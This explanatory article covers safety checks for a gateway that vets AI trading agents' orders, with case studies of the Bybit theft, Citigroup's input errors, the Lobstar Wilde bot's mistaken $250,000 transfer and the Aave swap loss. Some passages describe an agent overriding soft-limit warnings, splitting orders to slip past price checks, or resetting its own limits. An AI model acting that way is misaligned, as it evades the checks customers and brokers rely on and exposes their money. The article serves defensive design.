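A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the current state and compares the balances before and after. For the customer's two fund orders, this takes only simple arithmetic and would expose the reversed rebalance. Simulation is more useful for smart contracts, because running the contract's code can show effects that the function's name does not suggest.

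According to Algithami, mature blockchain systems increasingly require a simulation and a readable preview before a person approves a transaction. But simulation takes time. In the paper's sample settings, a conservative agent must simulate every transaction, while an active trading agent, which aims to respond within 100 milliseconds, skips simulation.

A simulation also goes out of date. *TxT* (2023), which describes a tool for testing Ethereum transactions on a modified node before sending them for real, says that a test result eventually stops matching what an identical transaction would do, which it calls "expiration". Security engineers know the general problem as time-of-check to time-of-use.

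The gateway's calculation can become outdated before the agent's orders execute, even in an ordinary brokerage account with no attacker. Suppose the gateway approves the agent's rebalance, and a moment later the customer notices the drift and makes the same trades on her phone. Her account is now at 60/40. If the agent's orders still go through, she ends up with 54% in stocks, even though the calculation was correct when the gateway made it.

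An attacker can also cause the change deliberately. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser-based cryptocurrency wallets, examined ten that have transaction simulators, including Coinbase's and MetaMask's, and found all ten vulnerable. The simulators run only one transaction at a time, so they miss the effect of another transaction that gets in first. An attacker who sees the user's transaction coming can place their own ahead of it in the same block and change something it depends on. The finding shows that the attack is possible against each wallet, not how often it happens. *WalletProbe* suggests warning users about contracts that are prone to the attack, which would help, but users would still have to guess whether one was coming.

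One remedy is to make approvals expire quickly. If they last a minute instead of an hour, prices and holdings have less time to change. But even a very short expiry won't stop an attacker who acts within the same block, and slow but legitimate requests will fail if it is too short.

The other remedy is to test the important conditions at the moment of execution. Algithami describes how this works on CoW Protocol, a trading service. Users sign the terms they will accept, including a minimum amount to receive, and firms compete to find the best way to fill the order. The service's rules make any settlement below the signed minimum invalid, whatever changed after the user signed.

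A minimum amount protects the price but not the customer's 60/40 split. To protect the split, the broker could check, just before sending the order, that she still owns the 1,320 shares she had when the gateway approved the sale. It could then set aside the 120 shares until the order fills or expires. If she had sold shares herself since the approval, the check would fail and the agent would have to start again from her new holdings.

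*Provable Compliance* (2026) combines both remedies for payments. Each approval covers one exact transaction for a limited time. Just before payment, the system rechecks everything, including the agent's authority, the required human approvals and the remaining budget. It then issues a credential that works once, for that transaction only. If a check fails, the system may not fall back on an earlier decision.

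### The Bybit theft

These methods all assume that whoever approves a transaction sees the one that will run. On 21 February 2025, that assumption failed at Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, which lost about $1.5 billion. Rivas, Santos and Sanz call it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025). The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Human staff, not AI agents, approved the transaction, but a gateway that sends an agent's request to a person for approval relies on the same kind of display to show that person the transaction.

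Bybit was moving funds from a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline, to one for everyday use. The cold wallet ran on Safe{Wallet}, which required at least three people to sign each transaction. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises the account Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, gave two hours after the theft. He was the last to sign. The signing page had Safe's genuine web address, and every signer saw the correct destination and transaction details on it. But the page sent different data to the Ledger, the hardware device that signs transactions.

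The transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the cold wallet with one the attackers had written, instead of transferring funds to Bybit's other wallet. This let the attackers empty the cold wallet. In its first statement, quoted in Wccftech's *ByBit Crypto Exchange Suffers a Sophisticated Attack*, Bybit said the display had shown "the correct address while altering the underlying smart contract logic."

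The false display came from Safe's side. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports interim findings from Sygnia, a forensic firm Bybit hired, that the attackers appear to have compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to plant a script aimed specifically at Bybit. Bybit (2025) said this allowed the attackers to "totally deceive signers" and that two outside firms had found no compromise of its own infrastructure. Bybit had an interest in that conclusion, but Safe accepted it too. According to DL News, Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials, but noted that Sygnia had found no vulnerability in its smart contracts.

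Requiring three signatures is meant to protect against one careless or dishonest person, but it gave little protection here because all the signers relied on the same page. According to Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident*, manipulating what signers saw went significantly beyond earlier attacks, which had only exploited the wallet's own functions.

The signers had a second source of information, the screen of the hardware device. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the transaction without verifying the full details there, and Zhou admitted that he had not checked them fully. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* lists signs a careful reader might have noticed, such as an unfamiliar address and an operation type unusual for routine transfers.

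Rivas and colleagues are more forgiving of the signers. They point out that a person could not read much of the data, so the genuine and altered transactions looked much alike. The unusual operation type did not prove fraud either, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transfer of the same type on 14 January. On this evidence, the signers could have caught the fraud, but a safeguard that depends on tired people comparing long strings of characters will fail fairly often.

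Software could have compared them more reliably. The altered transaction imitated a token transfer with an amount of zero. A gateway that checked only the amount against a spending limit would have passed it. A gateway that simulated the transaction and compared the result with the stated intent would have found that the expected transfer was missing. If it checked more than balances, it would also have found that control of the wallet had changed.

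Rivas and colleagues also found that the signatures did not match the transaction displayed to the other signers. Safe has since changed its server to reject any proposed transaction whose hash or signature does not match it. This check resembles the signer's hash check in Algithami's design. It would not have been a complete defence, because attackers who control the page can change whatever the page displays.

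### Readable decoding and its limits

The usual response to the Bybit attack is to decode each transaction into plain language somewhere the attacker does not control, such as on a hardware device with its own screen. Ethereum's EIP-712 standard for signing requests lets a wallet display named fields, such as the recipient and the amount, instead of a block of code. Rivas and colleagues argue that a device that supports the standard can protect a signer whose laptop is fully compromised, provided the signer reads the screen.

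But EIP-712 does not handle nested operations, where one transaction contains instructions for another. A device can display the outer fields correctly while the harmful instruction remains a string of characters in the last field. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet contract, limited to the few kinds of transfer it needed. That would have left no nested instruction to decode and no general-purpose command for the attackers to misuse.

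Readable text can also be misleading. In *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, one participant objects that a malicious contract could have a correct-looking description but code that does something else. The discussion also raises the possibility that Ledger's devices fetch their translations from a central database to save space, in which case someone who compromised the database could mislead every device that relied on it. Storing the translations of the most important contracts on the device, and restricting it to a list of approved addresses, would reduce this risk but make the device less flexible.

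A separate checking service avoids the problem of tired readers, and Rivas and colleagues think one that tested transactions against set policies might have prevented the theft. But the attackers at Bybit submitted the signed transaction themselves, which they could do because the blockchain accepted validly signed transactions from anyone. They would have bypassed a service that only reviewed transactions before Bybit's staff submitted them. To stop them, the service would have had to control one of the required signatures and withhold it when a transaction failed the check. Halborn recommends a similar separation for AI agents, in which the agent proposes an action and a policy engine with fixed rules decides whether signing can go ahead.

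For a retail broker, the agent's chat window is the equivalent of the compromised page. If the customer approves trades there, she sees whatever the agent writes, which may not match the order it sends. The broker can avoid this by asking for approval in its own app, with text generated from the decoded order. "Sell $6,000 of the bond fund and buy $6,000 of the stock fund" would accurately describe the reversed rebalance, but she might still approve it out of habit. Adding "stocks go from 66% to 72%; your target is 60%" would make the mistake much harder to miss.

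## Checks on order size, volume and repetition

The table lists the checks a gateway can run once it has decoded an order, ranked roughly by how much information they need. The first needs only the order and a price, while the last needs a record of what the agent sent earlier. The right-hand column applies each check to the customer's correct sale of 120 shares at $50, assuming that two million shares of her stock fund are traded on a normal day.

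| Check | What the gateway calculates | The correct sale |
|---|---|---|
| Value per order | Quantity × reference price | 120 × $50 = $6,000 |
| 24-hour volume | Value of orders accepted in the last 24 hours + value of this order | $0 + $6,000 = $6,000 |
| Resulting position | Shares held − shares in open sell orders − shares in this order | 1,320 − 0 − 120 = 1,200 |
| Resulting exposure | Value of all holdings after the order, excluding cash ÷ account value | $94,000 ÷ $100,000 = 94% |
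| Share of normal volume | Quantity ÷ average number of shares traded in a day | 120 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.006% |
| Message rate | Orders, changes and cancellations received in the last minute | 1 |
| Repetition | Recent orders with the same account, fund, side and quantity | 0 |

The customer's mandate sets limits only for the first two, so the broker would have to choose the other limits. A busy gateway might also count messages before running other checks, since it can do that without reading them.

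### Value per order

Suppose the agent needs to sell $6,000 of the stock fund but reads "6,000" as a number of shares. At $50 a share, the order is worth $300,000, which is 30 times the customer's limit, so the gateway rejects it.

A limit on an order's dollar value works only if the gateway multiplies the number of shares by a reference price, meaning a price obtained independently of the order. An agent trying to sell quickly might set a minimum price of $1 a share. If the gateway used that figure, it would value an order to sell 6,000 shares at $6,000 and could approve it, although the shares would sell for about $50 each, or $300,000 in total.

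If the agent makes a smaller mistake and sells 160 shares instead of 120, the order is worth $8,000 and passes the $10,000 limit. If the agent then buys $8,000 of bonds, the customer ends up with 58% in stocks instead of 60%. The limit caps the size of any single mistaken order, but it can't detect that 160 was the wrong number. A $7,000 limit would have blocked this order, but it would also block some correct rebalances after larger market moves.

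Professional systems usually limit both the number of shares in an order and their value. FIX, a standard format for order messages, has separate codes for the two checks, listed in the FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*. A share limit is cruder, but it still works when the price feed fails. A gateway without a price cannot calculate an order's value, so the safe response is to reject the order until a price is available.

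### Totals, positions and market volume

An agent that may not send one $12,000 order could send two $6,000 orders instead, so the 24-hour limit applies to their combined value. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, a summary of recent European guidance on algorithmic trading, lists such cumulative checks among the controls firms need, so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting an order.

The 24 hours should be a rolling window. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can trade $25,000 at 11:59 pm and another $25,000 two minutes later. Even a rolling limit mainly slows the agent down. An agent that only sold stocks could sell the customer's whole $66,000 holding in just over 48 hours.

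The position check compares the order with her actual holdings. She owns 1,320 shares, so if she sold 6,000, she would have a short position of 4,680, meaning she had sold that many shares she did not own and would have to buy them later at the market price. The gateway can reject that order even if no dollar limit is set.

A broker could also cap the share of the account in any one fund. A 70% cap would stop the reversed rebalance, which takes stocks from 66% to 72%. But if stocks had drifted only to 63%, the reversed order would take them to 66% and pass.

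Exposure matters most when the account can borrow. If the customer has $150,000 of holdings, bought with $100,000 of her own money and $50,000 of borrowed money, a 4% fall in prices would cost her $6,000, or 6% of her own money. Each order that built up those holdings could have been under $10,000.

An order's share of normal trading volume shows whether it is large for its market, which the value check does not show. A $6,000 order is tiny in a large stock fund, but in a coin with a daily turnover of $10,000 it would be 60% of a day's trading and would probably move the price.

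In May 2018, Citigroup's London trading firm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, lost $2.7 million after splitting an order that an exchange had rejected as too large. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, describes the trade in its *Final Notice* (2024). A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number simultaneously at the closing price. This was 1.5 times the stock's average daily volume. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a €20 million limit on single orders. Staff split the purchase into two smaller orders and got the first, for two million shares, into the closing auction with no limit on price. They did not notice until afterwards that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase had pushed the price up, and the price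 fell back the next morning.

The exchange's size limit rejected both oversized orders, but people then split the purchase into orders small enough to pass, and it went ahead without the matching sale. A rebalance can fail in the same way on a smaller scale. If the gateway passes the sale of stocks and then rejects the purchase of bonds, the customer is left with $6,000 in cash that she didn't ask for. The gateway can reduce this risk by checking both orders before it passes either.

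### Message rate and repeated orders

A value limit does little to stop an agent from sending many tiny orders. An agent stuck in a loop could send 900 orders of $1 each and use only $900 of its allowance. The orders would still burden the broker's systems, and they would be good evidence that something has gone wrong with the agent. Rebalancing two funds takes a handful of messages, so a limit of ten messages a minute would rarely inconvenience the customer.

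Repeated orders are more dangerous because they can look normal. Suppose the agent sends the correct rebalance, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent sends both orders again. Each order is worth $6,000, so the four total $24,000, just under the 24-hour limit. All of them pass, and the customer ends up with 54% in stocks.

A single-use number lets the gateway catch an exact copof a request, but an AI agent may send a new request with a new number when its first attempt appears to have failed. The gateway then has to compare the contents of the requests. Checking for identical quantities isn't enough, because the agent might recalculate the order at a slightly different price and ask for a slightly different number of shares. A broker could treat orders whose quantities are within 5% of each other as possible duplicates.

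Some customers want to buy the same amount several times in an hour, so asking the customer about an apparent duplicate is probably better than always rejecting it. The broker can also prevent many duplicates by giving agents a reliable way to look up the status of an earlier order before they retry.

### Orders that arrive at the same moment

The 24-hour limit can fail even when the formula and the figures are right. Suppose the agent has not traded today and sends three $10,000 orders at once. The gateway runs on several servers, and each takes one order:

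1. All three servers read the day's total, which is $0, so each sees $25,000 of allowance left.
2. Each compares its own $10,000 order with the $25,000 and approves it.
3. Each adds $10,000 to the day's total.

The gateway has now passed $30,000 of orders under a $25,000 limit. Testing one order at a time would never reveal this fault. An agent can trigger it by accident, because software often sends independent requests in parallel to save time.

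A gateway can stop simultaneous orders from together exceeding a limit by reserving each order's value when it accepts the order. It reads the remaining allowance, checks the order against it and subtracts the order's value in one indivisible step, and no other order can use the allowance until that step finishes. If three $10,000 orders arrive against a $25,000 allowance, the first reduces it to $15,000 and the second to $5,000, so the gateway rejects the third.

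If the exchange rejects an order, or the agent cancels it, the gateway should return the unused part of the reservation to the agent's allowance. Otherwise the agent will run out of allowance without having traded. If the connection to the exchange fails and the gateway cannot tell whether an order arrived, it should keep the reservation until it finds out. The total should cover the whole account. If the gateway keeps a separate total for each agent, a customer's two agents can trade $50,000 a day between them.

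### What US and EU rules require

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that ended "naked" access in the US, makes several of these checks compulsory. *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker with market access to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters", either one at a time or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. It must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

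The rule gives no figures, and the financial controls exist to limit the broker's own exposure. A customer who sells shares she has fully paid for creates little risk for her broker, so the broker could comply with the rule and still pass a $60,000 sale of her stock fund. Her $10,000 limit protects her from large sales like this one, which the rule mostly does not address.

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6. It covers investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access to a trading venue. Article 15 requires limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages. It also requires a throttle on repetition. After a strategy has executed a set number of times, the trading system must shut off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The US rule does not explicitly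 require a message limit or a throttle.

RTS 6 also bears on the concurrency fault, because firms must "immediately" count every order they send to a venue towards their limits. A firm that counts only completed trades would break this requirement. But counting each order when it is sent doesn't prevent the fault if two servers approve orders before either sends one. A firm can prevent this by reserving room under the limit when it accepts each order.

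Article 15 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked only as a temporary exception for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. A retail broker could do something similar by letting the customer approve a single $12,000 order in the broker's own app. That would be safer than having her raise her limit to $12,000, because she might forget to lower it again.

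Whether RTS 6 covers a retail customer's AI agent is less clear. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interprets algorithmic trading broadly in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It includes automated decisions to rebalance a portfolio, even if a person approves the orders before they are sent. It also treats a firm as trading by algorithm if the firm executes orders that another market participant's algorithm initiated. The briefing deals mainly with professional firms, and it is debatable whether a customer with a chatbot is a "market participant". Still, a European broker that admits such agents would be unwise to assume that RTS 6 does not apply.

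### Coinbase's caps

Companies that give agents access have introduced most of the limits that customers can set to protect themselves. For example, Coinbase's Agent Controls, announced on 11 November, include a cap on each trade, a 24-hour cap and an automatic stop after losses (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades*, 2026).

The per-trade cap is an amount in US dollars, such as $100. The 24-hour cap applies to the agent's total trading in that period. According to The Paypers, a trade that would exceed it does not go through. Coinbase also plans to let customers choose which types of product an agent can trade, so they could allow shares but not derivatives.

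The caps matter most for customers who skip the isolated portfolio. Coinbase lets an agent use the main account instead, where the customer's whole balance is at risk unless another limit applies. A broker would normally have its own limits too, and the gateway should apply the lower of the two. If the customer allows $10,000 an order and the broker allows $8,000 for a newly connected agent, the gateway should reject any order above $8,000.

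### Hard and soft limits at Citigroup

A gateway can apply a hard limit, which rejects any order that exceeds it, or a soft limit, which shows a warning that someone can override. Citigroup's London firm had both on 2 May 2022, but a trader there still sent $189 billion of mistaken orders to a selling algorithm. This was a human error that didn't involve AI, but the firm's controls served the same purpose as a gateway.

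The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, describes a trader's input error in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit cost more than $7,000, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

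| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed on to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted there, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
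| Actually sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader checked the size first. The field he or she looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

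A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 from hard limits and 646 from soft ones. One soft limit, of $100 million on the whole basket, addressed this type of error, but without price data its warning could not display the basket's value. The trader overrode every soft warning with one click and then clicked "OK" on a final box that did show a total of about $196 billion.

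The hard limits stopped more than half the basket by value, which no warning did. But they applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, and most of the 349 orders fell below both limits. The $2 billion limit was about 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader meant to sell.

The London desk had no hard limit on a basket's total value, although the New York desk had introduced one in 2013. The London desk also had no hard limit on the share of daily volume for orders sent to the algorithm, only a soft limit of 30%. According to the FCA, either hard limit would have cancelled every order in the basket if set at the level Citigroup used elsewhere, which was $4 billion for a basket and 95% of average daily volume for each stock.

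Citigroup's staff were slow to react to the orders that got through. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. The trader discovered the error and cancelled the remaining orders 14 minutes after placing them. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

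Within two weeks, Citigroup had added the $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million. These changes would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but a $3 billion basket, over 50 times the intended size, would still fall under the basket limit. A bank that sometimes sells very large baskets can't set its hard limits close to its typical order size, whereas a retail customer who rebalances two funds can, because her normal orders vary much less.

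In 2024, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, where some of Citigroup's mistaken orders were executed. ESMA said most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were not always robust.

Soft limits are weaker still when an AI agent receives the warning. If the gateway displays "Override and continue?", an agent trying to finish a rebalance may well answer yes, and it can do so in milliseconds. The gateway should therefore put the question to the customer and ignore any answer from the agent. One sentence such as "This sale is five times larger than any your agent has made" would be more useful to her than a list of 711 warnings.

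### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an AI agent made a size error, and apparently nothing was in place to stop it. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent, a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde. On 20 February, according to ForkLog, he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the bot and directed the token's fees to the bot's wallet.

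Two days later, a user on X asked the bot for 4 SOL, saying that his uncle needed medical treatment. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the bot tried to send him 52,439 of its namesake tokens but sent about 52,439,000, worth roughly $250,000. At that price, 52,439 tokens were worth about $250. The tokens traded so thinly that the recipient could reportedly sell them for only about $40,000.

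This looks like a slip of three decimal places, but The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the bot's record of its existing balance. The bot then mistook everything in the wallet for a recent purchase and gave it away. If so, its request matched its wrong information about the wallet, and asking it to double-check would probably not have helped. Pash had told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder.

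A limit of $10,000 a transaction would have stopped the transfer under either explanation and at any of the reported values, from the $40,000 the recipient could raise to the $441,000 in the Bitcoin Street Journal's headline. A 24-hour limit of $25,000 would have stopped it too, as would a position check that blocked any transfer emptying the wallet. A limit on the number of tokens would have worked even without a price for the token.

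The message rate and repetition checks would have missed the bot's transfer because the bot sent only one. The share-of-volume check might also have missed it. The transfer was large for such a thin market, but it was a gift, and a gateway may apply that check only to trades. The same problem can affect the value checks. The published descriptions of Coinbase's caps refer to trades, but its agents can also make payments, so a gateway needs limits that cover every way of moving money out.

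A dollar limit also has to be low relative to the wallet's balance. A $10,000 limit would have let the bot give away all its tokens if it had held only $9,000 worth. For an agent whose job includes sending small tips, a limit per transfer of perhaps $500 or 1% of the balance, whichever is lower, would have allowed the intended gift and kept the mistake small.

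## Checks on price and slippage

An order can pass every size check and still lose money because of its price. If the customer's agent sells 120 shares of her stock fund at $45 when the market price is $50, she loses $600, even though the order is small and in the right direction.

A price can turn out worse than expected for two reasons. Price impact comes from the order itself, because a large sale uses up the best bids and the rest of it sells at lower ones. Slippage comes from events between the quote and the trade, such as a market move. *Don't Let MEV Slip* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a study of trading costs on the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, measures price impact from the market price to the quote, and slippage from the quote to the final price. If the market price is $50, the quote is $49.90 and the sale brings $49.85, the price impact is 0.2% and the slippage is 0.1%.

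A limit on slippage alone does not cover any loss already in the quote. To protect the customer, the gateway should use the market price as the expected price in her mandate, so that her 0.5% tolerance covers both the loss in the quote and the slippage.

### A price floor in an order book

A stock exchange matches orders in an order book, a list of the prices at which people will buy and sell. For the customer's sale, the gateway calculates a minimum price by multiplying the $50 reference price by one minus her 0.5% tolerance, which gives $49.75. For the purchase of the bond fund at $25, the same tolerance sets a maximum price of $25.125.

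The gateway can enforce the price floor by accepting only limit orders, which set the worst acceptable price, and rejecting market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. The exchange then applies the floor when the trade happens, even if the price has moved since the gateway's check.

Suppose the only bids for the fund are for 50 shares at $49.98, 40 at $49.80 and 100 at $49.60. A market order for 120 shares would sell into all three bids at an average of about $49.83, which is 0.35% below the reference price and within her tolerance. A limit order at $49.75 would sell only 90 shares, because the limit applies to every share, not to the average. The gateway would then have to cut the bond purchase from $6,000 to the $4,491 raised by the sale.

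### Price collars

Many exchanges also have price collars, which stop trades too far from a recent market price. The exchange sets a band around a reference price, such as the last trade or an average over several minutes. It rejects an order that would trade outside the band, or holds the order at the band's edge. With a 5% collar around $50, a market order to sell could not trade below $47.50.

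US stock exchanges share a system of this kind, called Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. The price limits in the EU's RTS 6 are also collars, and investment firms apply them before their orders reach the exchange.

Collars are mainly meant to prevent crashes, so they are too wide to protect a small investor from an ordinary bad price. A sale at $47.50 would cost the customer $300, ten times what her mandate allows. Collars also move with the market. If an exchange used the last trade as its reference price, an agent selling in a thin market could push the price down by 4% three times in a row. Each drop would fall within a 5% collar, but the price would end up 11.5% lower. Using an average price over several minutes would slow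 this down but not prevent it, so the gateway needs a tighter price floor of its own.

### Trading against a pool

Many cryptocurrency exchanges use an automated market maker, such as Uniswap, instead of an order book. People trade with a pool that holds two kinds of token, and a formula sets the price from the ratio of the two amounts. Adams and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which a trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged.

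Suppose the pool holds x of the token a trader is selling and y of the token she wants. She puts in an amount d and takes out an amount q. Ignoring fees:

1. The product must stay the same, so (x + d)(y − q) = xy.
2. Solving for q gives her output: q = y·d/(x + d).
3. At the price before her trade, she would have received y·d/x.
4. Her output is smaller than that by a fraction d/(x + d), which is the price impact.

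The impact depends only on the size of the trade relative to the reserve. Uniswap's *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) compares a $10,000 trade in a $200,000 pool with the same trade in a $20 million pool. If half of each pool's value is in each token, the formula gives an impact of 9.1% in the small pool and 0.1% in the large one. Newer versions of Uniswap let people concentrate their money in a chosen price range, so the impact in those versions depends on how much money is available near the current price.

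If the customer's stock and bond funds were tokens worth $50 and $25, a pool might hold 20,000 stock tokens and 40,000 bond tokens, or $1 million of each. Selling 120 stock tokens would get her 238.57 bond tokens instead of 240. That is a price impact of 0.596%, or about $36, so the trade would fail her 0.5% limit.

The trade might still pass the limit in a trading app. According to *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on DEXes* (2023), traders on these exchanges set a minimum output equal to the quote × (1 − tolerance), and the trade executes only if it pays at least that much. But the quote of 238.57 tokens already includes the price impact. Taking 0.5% off gives a minimum of 237.38, which is 1.1% below the market value of what she is selling. The gateway should instead take 0.5% off the market value of 240 tokens, which gives a minimum of 238.8, more than this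 pool would pay.

### Splitting an order to pass the check

An agent whose trade fails the price check might try again with two smaller ones. In the same pool, with no fees and no other trades in between, the results would be:

| Sale | Bond tokens received | Loss against the price just before the sale | Loss against the price at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 tokens at once | 238.57 | 0.596% | 0.596% |
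| First 60 tokens | 119.64 | 0.299% | 0.299% |
| Next 60 tokens | 118.93 | 0.298% | 0.894% |
| Both halves together | 238.57 | – | 0.596% |

If the gateway checks each half against the price just before it is sold, both halves pass, but the customer receives the same amount as she would have from the single sale that failed. An agent could use up her whole $25,000 daily allowance this way in eight orders, each with an impact of about 0.3%. Together the orders would cost her about $610, although her tolerance on $25,000 is only $125.

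To fix this, the gateway should measure every order in a rebalance against the market price when the agent decided on the rebalance. It should record that price itself when the agent first proposes the rebalance. With this check, the customer's allowance is $30 for the whole sale. The first half uses about $9 and the second would use about $27 more, so the second fails. As with the size checks, the gateway should check the full plan before the first order goes out.

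Splitting a sale is sometimes good practice. After the first sale, stock tokens are slightly cheaper in the pool than elsewhere, so other traders have a reason to buy them there, which pushes the price back up. If the agent waits for that, its second sale costs less. Uniswap recommends splitting large swaps for this kind of reason. When losses are measured against the decision price, an agent that waits shows a smaller total loss, and the check still catches one that sends both halves at once.

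The decision price can't stay in force forever. If the market has fallen by 2% since the morning, every remaining sale will fail the check even if the agent trades perfectly. The gateway could set a new reference price after, say, an hour. But it shouldn't set one whenever the agent asks, because the agent could then ask before each small order.

### The $50 million swap on Aave

On 12 March 2026, a trader lost almost $50 million on an order that had a slippage limit of 1.21%. The trader used the website of Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, to exchange $50.4 million of deposits in USDT, a digital dollar, for Aave's own token, AAVE. The trader received about $36,000 worth of AAVE. Aave and CoW Swap, the trading service behind Aave's swap page, published reports two days later. The reports largely agree on the basic facts, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems*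 (2026).

The 1.21% slippage limit worked as designed. Aave engineer Martin Grabina (2026) wrote that the problem was "the accepted quote with 99% price impact", and that the trader received 0.7% more than expected. CoW put the quote at about 329 AAVE, although Grabina gave a figure below 140. Taking 1.21% off 329 gives a minimum of 325 tokens, which the trade met. At market prices, $50.4 million was worth more than 400,000 tokens, so a minimum set 1.21% below that amount would have stopped the trade.

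Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* traces the money through the blockchain. The order first exchanged the USDT for about $38 million of ether (ETH), then sent all of it to a pool on the exchange SushiSwap that held about $73,000 in total. If half of that was ether, the formula above gives a price impact of 99.9%. The trader received nearly all the AAVE in the pool. Because y·d/(x + d) is always less than y, a pool of this kind never runs out and will quote a price for an order of any size.

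An outdated computation limit in CoW's software made things worse. Some of CoW's solvers, the firms that compete to fill its orders, offered routes that would have returned $5–6 million, but the limit caused those quotes to fail verification. Only the 329-token quote passed, and CoW used it to set the order's limit price. Another solver later found a better route and won two auctions, but never got the trade onto the blockchain.

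Fixing these faults would have saved the trader several million dollars, but even the best quotes meant a loss of about 90%. A gateway that only compared quotes with one another would have picked the best one despite that loss. It would have needed an independent price for AAVE to detect that every quote was very bad. Coin Metrics suggests splitting orders of this size across time and venues, and using pre-trade checks to exclude pools with very little liquidity.

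Aave had shown a warning of 99.9% price impact, and the trader ticked a box accepting a possible loss of the full amount. The warning was therefore a soft limit, like the pop-up Citigroup's trader dismissed. Aave has since introduced Aave Shield, which blocks swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns it off in the settings. This would have stopped the $50 million swap, but 25% is far too loose for a routine rebalance, since it would allow a loss of up to $1,500 on the customer's $6,000 sale.

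Accounts differ on whether a bot also attacked the order. Coin Metrics describes a sandwich attack, in which a bot trades both before and after its victim. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* argues that the bot traded only afterwards and did not cause the loss. Rekt's account seems more likely, because Coin Metrics writes that all the bot's steps ran in a single transaction, and one transaction can't run both before and after another. The trader also received roughly the quoted amount, so interference after the quote can't explain much of the loss. The bot kept about $10 million, and the firm that assembled the block received a further $27–34 million, depending on the estimate.

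Cosmos documents a stricter check in its Skip Go API, a service that finds routes for token trades. By default, the service refuses a trade if the expected price impact is above 10%, or if the tokens coming out are worth over 10% less in dollars than those going in. It also refuses if it can calculate neither figure. But a program can turn these refusals into warnings by setting "allow_unsafe" to true. The gateway should set this field itself and ignore the agent's value, because an agent should not be able to change any of its limits.

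### When the reference price is wrong

All of these checks depend on a reliable reference price. Coin Metrics found that the price of AAVE in the SushiSwap pool rose from about $118 to about $306,000 during the incident. A gateway that used that pool as its price source would briefly have valued AAVE at the inflated price.

For a widely traded fund, the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer is usually a good reference price. For a token, the gateway can take the median price from several large exchanges, so one thin market can't distort the result. It shouldn't rely on the venue that will fill the order.

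Each price also needs a timestamp so that the gateway can reject any price older than a set age, perhaps a few seconds for a busy market. Suppose the gateway's feed stopped updating at $50 and the stock fund has since risen to $51. The gateway would allow a sale at $49.80, which is 2.4% below the market price. If the fund had fallen to $49.50 instead, the gateway would keep its floor at $49.75 and block a sale at the market price.

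Someone may also manipulate the reference price. Zellic's *Transparent intent of redeemal might lead to unintended consequences*, an audit finding, describes a possible attack on Cove, whose software rebalances baskets of tokens through CoW Swap. The attacker places an unusually generous order, which raises CoW's quote, and Cove's software uses that quote to set its minimum output. The attacker then cancels the order, and the market may be unable to meet that minimum. The inflated quote can therefore block a good trade, while a quote that was too low would let a bad sale through.

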